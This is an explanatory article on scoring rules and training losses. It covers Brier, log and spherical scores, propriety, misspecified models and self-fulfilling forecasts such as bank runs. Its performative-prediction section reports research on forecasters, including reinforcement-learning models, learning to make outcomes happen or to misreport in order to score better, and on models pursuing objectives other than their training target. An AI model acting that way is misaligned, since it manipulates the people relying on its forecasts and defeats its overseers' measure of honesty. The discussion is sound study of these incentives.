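# Whether the choice of scoring rule or training loss is a value judgement

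## Scoring rules, training losses and the question of neutrality

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability once the outcome is known. Meteorologists developed the idea to grade weather forecasts. Public forecasting tournaments now use scoring rules to rank entrants, and engineers use them to train machine learning models that output probabilities. In training, the formula is usually called a loss, and it measures how bad a prediction was, given what happened. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its average loss.

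Under several popular losses, a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. These losses differ in how heavily they penalize a wrong probability, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Anyone who chooses one of them for training or grading therefore treats some mistakes as more important than others, perhaps without noticing. Whether this makes the choice a value judgement, and whether any loss avoids the problem, is disputed.

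### Why some penalties reward an honest 0.7

Suppose the true chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and a forecaster states a probability q. The simplest penalty is the absolute error, which is the distance between q and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and a dry day as 0. The penalty is 1 − q if it rains and q if it doesn't, so the average penalty is 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q.

The expected penalty keeps falling as q rises to 1. It is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1, so a forecaster who wants to minimize the penalty will say that rain is certain. The best report is 1 for any true probability above one half and 0 for any below it; the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set the proof as an exercise.

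Squaring the error fixes this. The average penalty, called the Brier score, becomes 0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q², which is lowest at exactly q = 0.7. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the penalty is −ln q on a rainy day and −ln(1 − q) on a dry one. Its average is also lowest at q = 0.7. A forecast of q = 1 has an infinite average log loss, because it gives dry weather zero probability and three days in ten are dry.

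The average penalties, when the true chance of rain is 0.7, are these:

| Stated chance of rain | Absolute error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Statisticians call a loss proper if no stated probability has a lower expected loss than the true one, and strictly proper if every other stated probability has a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the example of the zero-one score, which gives one point when the outcome the forecaster rated most likely occurs. If the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99 leads to the same average score of 0.7. The zero-one score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, while the absolute error is not proper at all.

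"True probability" can mean two things in these definitions, though the inequality is the same for both. For a person paid by score, it is their own belief, and strict propriety gives them a reason to report it. For a model in training, it is the actual frequency of outcomes in the source of the data, and strict propriety means that the model's average loss is lowest when it matches that frequency.

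### Three scores and their origins

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where the grading of forecasts had been contentious for decades. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters could find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather, and so ended up "hedging". He wanted a scheme that "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way", and proposed the squared score for probability forecasts. He also noted a standing objection to all forecast grading, that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful. Strict propriety removes the reason to hedge but does not by itself resolve this objection.

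The logarithmic score came two years later from the statistician I. J. Good. Good, in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprint 1992), which grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and mentioned a connection with information theory. A third rule, the spherical score, came out of psychology in the 1960s. The formulas, for a stated probability q of an event, or stated probabilities q₁ to qₘ of m possible outcomes, are:

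| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Many outcomes, outcome k happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) | −ln qₖ |
| Brier score | (1 − q)² | q² | (1 − qₖ)² plus the squares of all the other stated probabilities |
| Spherical score | q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | qₖ / √(q₁² + … + qₘ²) |

The spherical score is a reward, so higher is better. Its denominator is the geometric length of the vector whose coordinates are the stated probabilities. Brier's own formula was written for many outcomes. With only two, it gives twice the two-outcome figure in the table, which is why Brier's scores ran from 0 to 2 where many later writers use 0 to 1. Doubling a loss does not change which forecast scores better.

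With three or more outcomes, scoring rules also differ in whether they depend on how probability is divided among the outcomes that did not occur. Suppose two forecasts are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the first outcome happens. Log loss is 0.511 for both, because it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Statisticians call such a loss local. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.26 for the first forecast and 0.24 for the second, which spread its remaining probability evenly. The second forecast also does better under the spherical score.

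In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. They trace the general theory for a finite set of outcomes to McCarthy and to Leonard Savage, who in 1971 made scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

The main result can be seen in a graph of an honest forecaster's expected loss against the true probability p. For the Brier score, the graph is the curve p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. Stating a probability q amounts to choosing the tangent to this curve at q, and the tangent's height at p is the forecaster's expected loss if the true probability is p. The tangent lies above the curve everywhere except at q, so a forecaster minimizes expected loss by stating the true probability.

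The argument works for any curve that bends downwards throughout, not just this dome, and, given some technical conditions, every strictly proper loss comes from such a curve. There are infinitely many of these curves, so propriety narrows the choice of loss much less than the 0.7 example might suggest. The tournaments use different proper scores. Waghmare and Ziegel note that Good Judgment Open grades its forecasters with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score.

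### Language models and cross-entropy

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This is a forecast over tens of thousands or more possible outcomes, and in training the correct outcome is the token that comes next in the training text.

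Cross-entropy is the average log loss over those forecasts. Suppose the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. Their log losses are 0.693, 0.105 and 2.303, so the cross-entropy is 1.034. More than two thirds of the total loss comes from the token with probability 0.1. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the model with the lowest cross-entropy is also the one that gives the whole text the highest probability. Choosing a model this way is called maximum likelihood estimation, and it is the most popular method for estimating probability distributions.

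The "true probabilities" in this setting are the frequencies with which each token follows a given stretch of text, not the chances that a sentence is true. A strictly proper scoring rule gives a model the best expected score for matching these frequencies, even if the text is full of errors.

A predictor is calibrated when events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, it should snow on nine in ten of the days with a 90% forecast of snow. Calibration is only part of accuracy. In Brier's table of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times, so a forecast of 0.3 every time would have been calibrated. But it would have scored 0.42, which is worse than the 0.19 scored by the forecasts actually made.

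### Regret, and what is left to choose

Even an honest forecaster has some expected loss, because the outcome is uncertain. In the rain example, the honest forecast of 0.7 has an average Brier score of 0.21. Regret is the extra expected loss, on top of this unavoidable amount, from stating a wrong probability. In the picture of the dome, it is the gap between the line and the curve.

For the Brier score the algebra is short. The expected loss p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is unavoidable and the second is the regret. With many outcomes, the regret is the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities:

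(p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₘ − qₘ)²

For log loss, subtracting the honest forecaster's expected loss leaves the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution lies from another:

p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + pₘ ln(pₘ/qₘ)

Each of these is zero when the stated probabilities are the true ones and positive otherwise. All three rules are strictly proper, but they can rank wrong forecasts differently. In the earlier example, where the chance of rain is 0.7, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are both off by 0.2. The Brier score, in its two-outcome form, gives both a regret of 0.04. Under log loss, the overconfident forecast of 0.9 has the larger regret, 0.154 against 0.082. Under the spherical score, the forecast of 0.5 has the larger regret, 0.054 against 0.033.

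A model that could reach the true probabilities would minimise expected loss under every strictly proper scoring rule, so the choice of rule would not affect where training ended. Real models lack enough capacity, data or training to get there, so they have to be wrong somewhere. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and conclude that the rule should suit the application.

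How much the rankings differ depends on the setting. Bickel (2007), *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, examined five years of a Stanford University exam in which 1,030 students gave a probability to each of four possible answers. Over the whole exam, the three scores ranked the students in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.991 or higher, where 1 means an identical order. On single questions, the correlation between the Brier and logarithmic rankings fell as low as 0.906. In an older experiment on stock prices with 72 participants, it ranged from 0.768 to 0.938 over ten sessions. These figures describe people graded after the fact. A training loss also affects which errors a limited model removes and which it keeps.

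A small difference in ranking can still matter to someone who acts on the forecast. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 and an organiser cancels an outdoor event if the forecast chance is above 0.6. The forecast of 0.5 then leads to the wrong decision, while the forecast of 0.9 does no harm. If the organiser cancels only above 0.8, the forecast of 0.9 is the one that leads to the wrong decision. This cutoff is called a decision threshold, and it reflects how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

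If many losses reward the truth, does choosing one express a view about which mistakes matter? Here, a normative commitment means a ranking of errors by importance that comes with a choice, whether or not the chooser intended it. An engineer who picks log loss because it is the software's default may have no opinion about overconfidence, but the choice still ranks 0.5 above 0.9. This definition leaves open how serious the commitment is and whether some ranking might be natural enough to be called neutral.

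"Neutral", however, has several meanings. Brier was concerned with the forecaster, and a score is neutral in that sense if it gives the forecaster no reason to state a probability they don't believe. Every strictly proper loss qualifies, which is the main support for the view that any strictly proper loss will do. In 1998 the economist Reinhard Selten used the word to mean that regret stays the same when the true and stated probabilities are swapped. The Brier score has this symmetry. Under log loss, stating 0.9 when the truth is 0.5 gives a regret of 0.511, while stating 0.5 when the truth is 0.9 gives 0.368. Someone who prefers log loss can instead call a loss neutral if it is local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to what happened. Bickel reports proofs that only the Brier score has Selten's symmetry and that, with more than two outcomes, only log loss is local,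 so people who believe that one loss is neutral can disagree about which one it is. A loss could also be neutral between the people who use the forecast, such as the two organisers, if it favoured no decision threshold over another. Anyone who holds that every loss weights some decisions above others denies that any loss is neutral in this sense.

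## The view that any strictly proper loss will do

Every strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value at the true probabilities, so a model that training brings to that minimum will give the same probabilities whichever of these losses the engineer used. The choice would then affect only how fast the model learns and how much computation it needs, so it would be hard to call it a value judgement.

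### Why every strictly proper loss leads to the same model

Suppose a model forecasts rain from a barometer reading. The true probability of rain at each reading is the fraction of days with that reading on which rain follows. The model's expected loss is the average, over all readings, of the unavoidable loss plus the regret. Under a strictly proper loss, the regret at a reading is zero only when the model assigns the true probability. If the model can assign any probability at each reading, its expected loss is therefore lowest when it assigns the true probability at all of them.

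Any strictly proper loss leads to the true probabilities for every possible source of data. Waghmare and Ziegel prove this for very general inputs and outcomes. They also prove the converse, that any loss with this property must be strictly proper.

An engineer can't minimise the expected loss directly, only the average loss on a sample. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) gives conditions under which the fitted model converges as the sample grows. Under these conditions, every strictly proper loss leads to the true probabilities in the limit if the model can express them.

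Their storm example shows why this view is attractive. In a coastal town, fishermen and restaurant owners use the same storm forecast. Fishermen who go out in a storm can lose their equipment or their lives, so they might stay ashore if the chance of a storm is above 0.25. Restaurant owners lose money if they cut staff and no storm comes, so they might cut staff only if the chance is above 0.75. If the true chance is 0.4 and the forecaster says so, the fishermen stay ashore, the restaurants keep their full staff, and both groups have made the best decision by their own standards. The forecaster doesn't need to know what either group stands to lose, because the value judgements are in the thresholds that the users set themselves.

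The remaining differences are practical. If the model can express the truth, log loss makes the most efficient use of a large sample, which Elliott and colleagues give as the reason for its popularity. But computing log loss requires the model's probabilities to sum to one, and for some models calculating the total would take too much computation. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how researchers avoid this problem by using the Hyvärinen score, another strictly proper loss, which doesn't need the total. Progress with this method is part of the reason for the recent success of diffusion models, which generate images, audio and video. A researcher who switches to the Hyvärinen score because log loss is too hard to compute doesn't seem to be expressing a view about which errors matter.

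Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, call the choice of strictly proper rule "largely insignificant" when the model can express the true probabilities and there is enough data. They add that in practice forecasting models usually can't express them, and the data are always finite. Besides these two conditions, the argument holds only if the forecast does not affect the outcomes.

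### A model that can use only one feature

Suppose half of the patients referred to a clinic have a disease. A model has to estimate each patient's probability of having it but can use only one of two features, perhaps because each requires an expensive test.

Feature A picks out 10% of patients, none of whom have the disease. Among the other 90%, the rate is 5/9, or about 0.56. Feature B splits the patients into two equal groups, with rates of 0.68 and 0.32. Whichever feature the model uses, it does best to state the true rate in each group, so its expected loss is the unavoidable loss averaged over the groups. For the Brier score this is 0.9 × 5/9 × 4/9 = 0.222 with feature A and 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218 with feature B. The other figures come from the same calculation:

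| Features used | Brier score | Log loss | Spherical score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.707 |
| A only | 0.222 | 0.618 | 0.740 |
| B only | 0.218 | 0.627 | 0.752 |
| Both | 0.186 | 0.543 | 0.789 |

An engineer who trains with log loss gets a model that uses feature A, while one who trains with the Brier or spherical score gets a model that uses feature B. More data would not remove this difference, because the comparison already uses expected losses.

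The reason is that log loss puts relatively more weight than the Brier score on identifying patients who certainly don't have the disease, which feature A does. Without either feature, the model would give every patient a probability of 0.5. For a patient who certainly doesn't have the disease, this has a regret of 0.25 under the Brier score and 0.693 under log loss, which is 2.8 times as much. For a patient in feature B's high-risk group, the regrets are 0.032 and 0.066, a ratio of only about 2.

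The two models are useful to different doctors, neither of whom chose the loss. A doctor who sends patients home without further tests if their risk is below 5% can send home one in ten if the model uses feature A, but none if it uses feature B. A doctor who starts treatment at a risk above 60% can treat half the patients if the model uses feature B, but none if it uses feature A. Elliott and colleagues conclude that a forecaster who picks a scoring rule implicitly favours some decision makers over others, an idea that becomes a weighting of decision thresholds in the third view.

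A defender of the first view can reply that the fault lies with the model, and that the engineer should let it use both features. That works. The last row of the table assumes that the 10% of patients who are certainly healthy are split evenly between feature B's two groups. The model then outputs 0, 0.36 or 0.76, and does better than either one-feature model under all three scores. It couldn't do worse, since it could make the same predictions as either of them without using the other feature.

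Patton (2020) gives a general condition for this kind of agreement in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*. Every proper scoring rule ranks two forecasters the same way if one has all the other's information and more, and both use correct models with no estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the rule. In one of Patton's examples, one forecaster sees a signal that always shows whether an economic variable is getting a small push up or a small push down, which are equally likely. The other sees a "crisis" signal, which appears 5% of the time and comes with a large drop in the variable. Both make the best use of what they know. The crisis forecaster does better under losses that put more weight on errors at low values, and the other does better under losses that put more weight on errors at high values. These are forecasts of an average rather than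 a probability, but as in the clinic example, neither forecaster knows everything the other does.

Strictly proper losses can agree even when a model's capacity is limited. Suppose a model has to give every patient the same probability q, and half the patients are sick. Its expected loss is half the loss of stating q for a sick patient plus half the loss of stating q for a healthy one. This is the same as the expected loss for a single event with a true probability of 0.5, so every strictly proper loss is lowest at q = 0.5. The losses agree because the model can express the true overall rate of the disease, even though it can't distinguish between patients. The same holds within each group of the one-feature models, where all three scores lead to the same stated rates, although they favour different ways of dividing the patients into groups.

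Elliott and colleagues found the same mixture of agreement and disagreement in simulations. They generated a million cases in which the probability of an event was an S-shaped function of a cubic in one variable, x, and fitted a model with no cubic term. When x ranged evenly from −2.5 to 2.5, log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score gave almost the same fitted slope, 0.21 or 0.22. The model was wrong, but its errors were symmetric around zero and balanced out. When x ranged from −1 to 4 instead, with the same curve and model, the slopes were 0.60 for log loss, 0.51 for the Brier score and 0.45 for the spherical score.

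At x = 2, for example, those slopes give probabilities of 0.77, 0.73 and 0.71, when the true probability is 0.65. Someone with a decision threshold of 0.75 would act if they used the model fitted with log loss, but not if they used either of the others. Elliott and colleagues found that, for some thresholds, replacing log loss with another symmetric rule such as the Brier score could change the decision in about 15% of cases, though it made relatively little difference at a threshold of 0.6. They describe the symmetry needed for agreement as quite restrictive, and people fitting models to real data would not normally know whether it holds.

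### Limited data, rare outcomes and wrong labels

Even a model with the right form has to be estimated from a finite sample. Patton compared two models of a variable that depends on its own last five values, one using all five and the other only the last two. Patton refitted each on a moving window of 36 observations, or three years of monthly data. The five-value model had the right form but more estimation error, because it had three more parameters to estimate. It did better under squared error, but the two-value model did better under losses that differed enough from squared error, even though the expected value of every loss compared is lowest when the forecast is the true mean.

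For probabilities, log loss and the Brier score differ mainly in how they treat an event to which the model gave a very low probability. The table shows the loss when an event happens after the model gave it probability q, and how strongly that one case pushes the model to raise q. Many models adjust a probability through its log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), so the push is measured as the size of the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds. It is 1 − q for log loss and 2q(1 − q)² for the Brier score.

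| Stated probability of an event that happens | Log loss | Push under log loss | Brier score | Push under the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Under log loss, an event that the model gave a probability of 0.001 adds about as much loss as ten events that it gave 0.5. Under the Brier score it adds about as much as four, which is the most any single case can add. The two losses differ more in their gradients with respect to the model's logit. Under log loss, the gradient for the surprising event is about twice the gradient for an event at 0.5. Under the Brier score it is about 1/125 as large, so the model hardly changes in response.

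Whether it helps to cap the loss on a surprising case depends on why the case is in the data. Suppose a bank trains a model to detect fraud, and a clerk has marked an ordinary payment as fraudulent by mistake. The Brier score limits how much the wrong label affects the model. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (2021) mentions robustness as a reason to use losses with an upper limit, such as squared error. But if the payment really was fraudulent, and of a kind the model hasn't seen before, the Brier score makes the model slow to learn from it. An engineer deciding whether to use a capped loss has to estimate how many of the labels are wrong, which is a question of fact, but also has to make a value judgement about whether it is worse to miss a new kind of fraud or to block honest customers because of a clerk's mistake.

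With unlimited data and capacity, this difference would disappear, but the mistakes in the labels would remain. If clerks mislabel 1% of payments at random, every strictly proper loss leads the model to give a fraud probability of 0.01 to a kind of payment that is never fraudulent, because 1% of those payments are labelled fraudulent and the model learns only from the labels.

How much data the engineer needs also depends on the loss, and a sample that is easily large enough under the Brier score can be useless under log loss. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.001 and a model has to estimate it from 1,000 cases. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no events. If it contains none, the constant forecast with the lowest average loss on the sample is 0 under both losses. On new cases, the regret from forecasting 0 is one in a million under the Brier score but infinite under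 log loss, because the event will eventually happen.

Extreme events are scarce in the data, but they are often the ones people most want to forecast. Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts of UK wind speed from three kinds of model, ranging from simple statistical formulas to neural networks and generative models, all trained with standard proper scores. None of them, including the more flexible ones, gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Wessel and colleagues then added a term to the loss that penalised poor calibration at high wind speeds. This could make forecasts of extreme winds more reliable, but it made forecasts of ordinary winds less reliable. Anyone training these models therefore has to choose how much reliability in ordinary conditions to give up for better storm warnings, and keeping the standard loss is one such choice.

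### Forecasts that change the outcome

A rain forecast doesn't affect the rain. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that McCarthy's 1956 work on propriety explicitly assumed that the forecaster could not influence the event. This assumption is false for many other forecasts. A prediction of heavy traffic can lead drivers to take another road, and a prediction that a bank is about to fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money.

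Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If it publishes 0.1, most customers stay calm and the chance of a run really is 0.1. If it publishes 0.8, enough customers panic that the chance really is 0.8. Publishing either forecast makes it exactly right. The expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the forecast of 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the forecast of 0.8. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected loss and knows how customers will react will publish 0.1.

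Suppose the loss is increased by 0.2 whenever there is no bank run. If the forecast has no influence on whether a run happens, this raises the expected loss by 0.2 times the true chance of no run, whatever the forecast. The best forecast is therefore still the true probability, and the loss is still strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel call two losses equivalent if they differ only by a term like this, which depends only on the outcome, or by a positive multiplier. *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (2013) points out that equivalent rules lead to the same fitted model.

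When the forecast does influence the outcome, the charge matters:

| Published chance of a run | Expected Brier score | Expected charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The forecaster now scores better by publishing 0.8 and making a bank run likely. More capacity or data would not change this, because both forecasts are already perfectly accurate. The two losses are equivalent by the usual definition, but they lead to different events. This is the most serious problem for the view that any strictly proper loss will do, at least where forecasters have this kind of influence and use it to improve their scores.

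The plain Brier score isn't neutral here either. The expected score of a self-fulfilling forecast p is p(1 − p), which is low when p is close to 0 or 1, so the forecaster gains by making the outcome predictable. In the example, this happens to favour the calm outcome. But if the two self-fulfilling forecasts were 0.3 and 0.95, the expected scores would be 0.21 and 0.0475, and the forecaster would do better by causing the run.

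*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is usually not honest. Its example is also a bank run, with a formula for how the run's probability depends on the published forecast. Three forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, are self-fulfilling, and their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. If the newspaper exaggerates and announces that a run is certain, the run becomes more likely, with a probability of 0.946, and the expected score is 0.054, which is better than the score of any of the three honest forecasts.

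Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this problem. For any such rule, there are situations with exactly one self-fulfilling forecast in which another forecast scores better. To see how large the errors might be, they simulated random situations with five possible outcomes, in which the true probabilities depended linearly on the forecast. The average distance between the forecast with the best Brier score and the probabilities it brought about was 0.10 (the square root of the sum of squared differences). The situations were simplified, and the forecasters knew exactly how much influence they had, which real forecasters rarely do.

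For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as the designer likes, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But these rules make accuracy much more important at some probabilities than at others. In their construction, an error near 2/3 can matter exponentially more than an equal error near 1/2, and they prove that any rule with the same guarantee has a similar imbalance. They warn that an AI model trained this way might be much worse at predicting probabilities near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can give the guarantee. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model where the user can audit the expert.

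Another approach is to change what the forecaster predicts. Boeken and colleagues consider forecasts conditional on how people respond, such as the number of Covid-19 cases with social distancing and the number without it. If the forecast affects cases only through the policy, the right answer for each policy no longer depends on the forecast. But ordinary proper rules can still fail, because the forecaster can influence which policy the government chooses and therefore which forecast gets scored.

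Their other remedy is to score an estimate of the regret instead of the loss. In the newspaper example the regret is zero for both 0.1 and 0.8, and the charge of 0.2 cancels out, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer one to the other. But nobody observes regret directly. For the Brier score, two independent outcomes under the same forecast would be enough to estimate it, because the average of (q − y₁)(q − y₂) is (q − p)², where y₁ and y₂ are 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. A bank provides only one outcome, so this estimate isn't available.

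### Why training on fixed text does not directly create this incentive

A language model learns to predict text that people have already written. Whether it gives the next token a probability of 0.1 or 0.8, the training text stays the same, so the model can't lower its loss by making the text more predictable. The true frequencies are fixed, as in the rain example, and an extra term in the loss that depends only on the token would have no effect on training.

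The incentive can be absent even when a model trains on outcomes that its own forecasts have influenced. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a model that publishes a forecast, observes the outcome and then adjusts itself to reduce its loss, treating that outcome as fixed. For the Brier score, the average adjustment is proportional to the difference between the forecast and the true probability that the forecast brought about. In the newspaper example, the average adjustment is zero at forecasts of 0.1 and 0.8, and the penalty for no run doesn't affect it. Under suitable conditions, this kind of training settles on a self-fulfilling forecast. Which one depends on where the model started and on the details of the procedure, not on which has the lower expected loss. Repeatedly retraining a model on new data works in much the same way.

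Other training methods do create the incentive. In some forms of reinforcement learning, the model tries out different forecasts, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. If announcing a bank run leads to better scores, the model will learn to announce bank runs, even if nothing in the training process represents why this improves the score. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the same can happen less visibly if engineers try many training setups and keep the one whose models have the best total score. They also caution that a model may pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on, so the right incentives in training don't guarantee honest forecasts afterwards.

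## The view that one loss is neutral: the rival cases for log loss and the Brier score

Real models don't match the true probabilities exactly, so someone has to decide which of their errors matter most. One way to try to avoid that decision is to derive a loss from general requirements that apply whatever the forecast is for. Log loss and the Brier score are the main candidates, and their defenders start from different requirements.

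### Why only log loss is local

A local loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With three or more possible outcomes, log loss is the only strictly proper local loss, apart from versions that multiply it by a constant or add terms that depend only on the outcome.

Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the loss is f(q) when an outcome with stated probability q happens. An honest forecaster considers moving a tiny amount of probability from the second outcome to the first. With probability p₁ the first outcome happens and the loss changes at the rate f′(p₁). With probability p₂ the second happens and the loss changes at the rate −f′(p₂). If the third happens, the loss stays the same, because it is local. Honesty can be the best policy only if these effects cancel out on average:

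p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂)

This has to hold for every pair of probabilities that leaves some probability for the third outcome, so x f′(x) must be constant. The slope of f is then proportional to 1/x, and only a logarithm has that slope.

The argument fails when there are only two outcomes. The probability of "no" is one minus the probability of "yes", so every loss for a yes-or-no question is trivially local. The condition becomes p f′(p) = (1 − p) f′(1 − p), which the Brier score also satisfies, because both sides equal −2p(1 − p).

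Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, proved the result while looking for ways to grade students who state probabilities for the answers to a test. They called it a "negative result" in their abstract, and they thought the logarithmic score was unusable because a teacher can't give a student a score of minus infinity. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, used the same mathematics to argue for the logarithm. A scientist planning an experiment often has no clear idea how useful the results will be. Bernardo showed that if the scientist's task is to report a probability distribution, and the reward is smooth, strictly proper and local, then the best experiment is the one with the highest expected information in the logarithmic sense. This is a strong claim to neutrality, since it supports using log loss when people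 don't yet know what their forecasts are for.

Randall McCutcheon later proved that the loss doesn't need to be smooth, but the result does depend on a strict definition of "local". Waghmare and Ziegel describe a wider definition for continuous quantities, under which the score can also depend on how the forecast density changes near the outcome, so the Hyvärinen score counts as local. *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) widens the definition in a similar way for discrete outcomes, by letting the score depend on the probabilities of an outcome's designated neighbours.

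McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives an example to show why a loss should be local. Someone tosses a coin and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die. Either may be biased. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy gives 0.1 to tails followed by a six and 0.2 to tails followed by another number, so she thinks the die has a one in three chance of landing on six. Beatrice gives 0.15 to each, so she thinks the chance is one half.

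When the coin lands heads, Amy's Brier score is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse, even though they gave heads the same probability and the die was never rolled. McCutcheon doubts that anyone can give Amy a satisfactory explanation for this difference. Log loss gives them both 0.357.

A defender of the Brier score can say that it is fair to Amy on average. If she is right about the die, her expected score is better than Beatrice's, even though she loses a little when the coin lands heads. This defence is enough only if a score has to make sense over many cases and not in each one.

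Locality is also a drawback when some wrong answers are closer than others. Suppose the possible outcomes are no rain, light rain and heavy rain, and the day is dry. One forecaster gave them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gave them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first forecast was closer to right because it put more of the remaining probability on light rain. But log loss scores both forecasts equally, as in the earlier example with the same numbers, and the Brier score ranks the second higher. A loss that compares cumulative probabilities ranks the first higher, because the squared errors for "no rain" and "at most light rain" add up to 0.17 for the first forecast and 0.20 for the second. Someone who requires locality has therefore decided to give no credit for putting probability on outcomes close to the one that occurred.

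### Evidence, code lengths and bets

Log loss is directly connected to evidence. Suppose an observer thinks that one of two forecasters has the right probabilities but has no idea which. After each outcome, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of one forecaster by the probability that forecaster gave the outcome, divided by the probability the other gave it. The logarithm of the odds is therefore the difference between the forecasters' total log losses. If one forecaster's total is lower by 3, the odds are about 20 to 1 in that forecaster's favour. Only a local score can always agree with the evidence in this way, because the evidence depends only on the probabilities given to what happened. McCutcheon argues that a forecast should count as more accurate exactly when the outcome supports it more strongly.

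Log loss also measures the length of a message. Suppose four kinds of weather have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a weather station reports each day's weather in binary code. The code with the shortest average message uses 1, 2, 3 and 3 binary digits, which is the log loss of each outcome with logarithms to base 2. Its messages average 1.75 digits. If the designer had wrongly thought that all four kinds were equally likely, every message would be 2 digits long, and the extra 0.25 digits would be the regret.

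A gambler's log loss determines how fast their money grows. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 every day and a bookmaker pays two pounds for every pound staked on the right outcome. The gambler bets all their money each day, split between rain and no rain in proportion to their stated probabilities. The logarithm of their wealth then changes by an average of ln 2 minus their average log loss each day. Stating the true probability of 0.7 gives average growth of 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 a day. A gambler who says 0.9 gets 0.693 − 0.765 = −0.072 and gradually loses everything, despite being right that rain is more likely. A gambler who says 1 goes bankrupt on the first dry day.

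These connections to gambling and coding give log loss a clear meaning, which is an advantage over a squared difference between probabilities. But they matter only for particular uses. A gambler who stakes a fixed ten pounds a day doesn't care about the growth rate of a fortune, and most people who read a weather forecast don't use it to design a code.

Logarithms have another convenient property, which is that the score doesn't depend on how someone groups the questions. McCutcheon compares two forecasts of rain in New York and Tokyo, treating the weather in the two cities as independent. One forecaster says 1/2 for each city. The other says 1/3 for New York and 4/5 for Tokyo. It rains in both:

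| | Forecaster who said 1/2 and 1/2 | Forecaster who said 1/3 and 4/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier scores for the two cities, added together | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| Brier score for one question with four possible answers | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| Log loss, calculated either way | 1.386 | 1.322 |

The Brier score favours the second forecaster when the forecasts are graded as two questions and the first when they are graded as one. The grader has to choose between these formats, and the score does not determine which is right. The problem is greater in a knockout tournament with 64 players, which has 2⁶³ possible sets of results. The Brier score for the whole tournament requires a probability for every possible set, while log loss needs only the probabilities for the 63 matches that took place.

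### A bound on the regret of other losses

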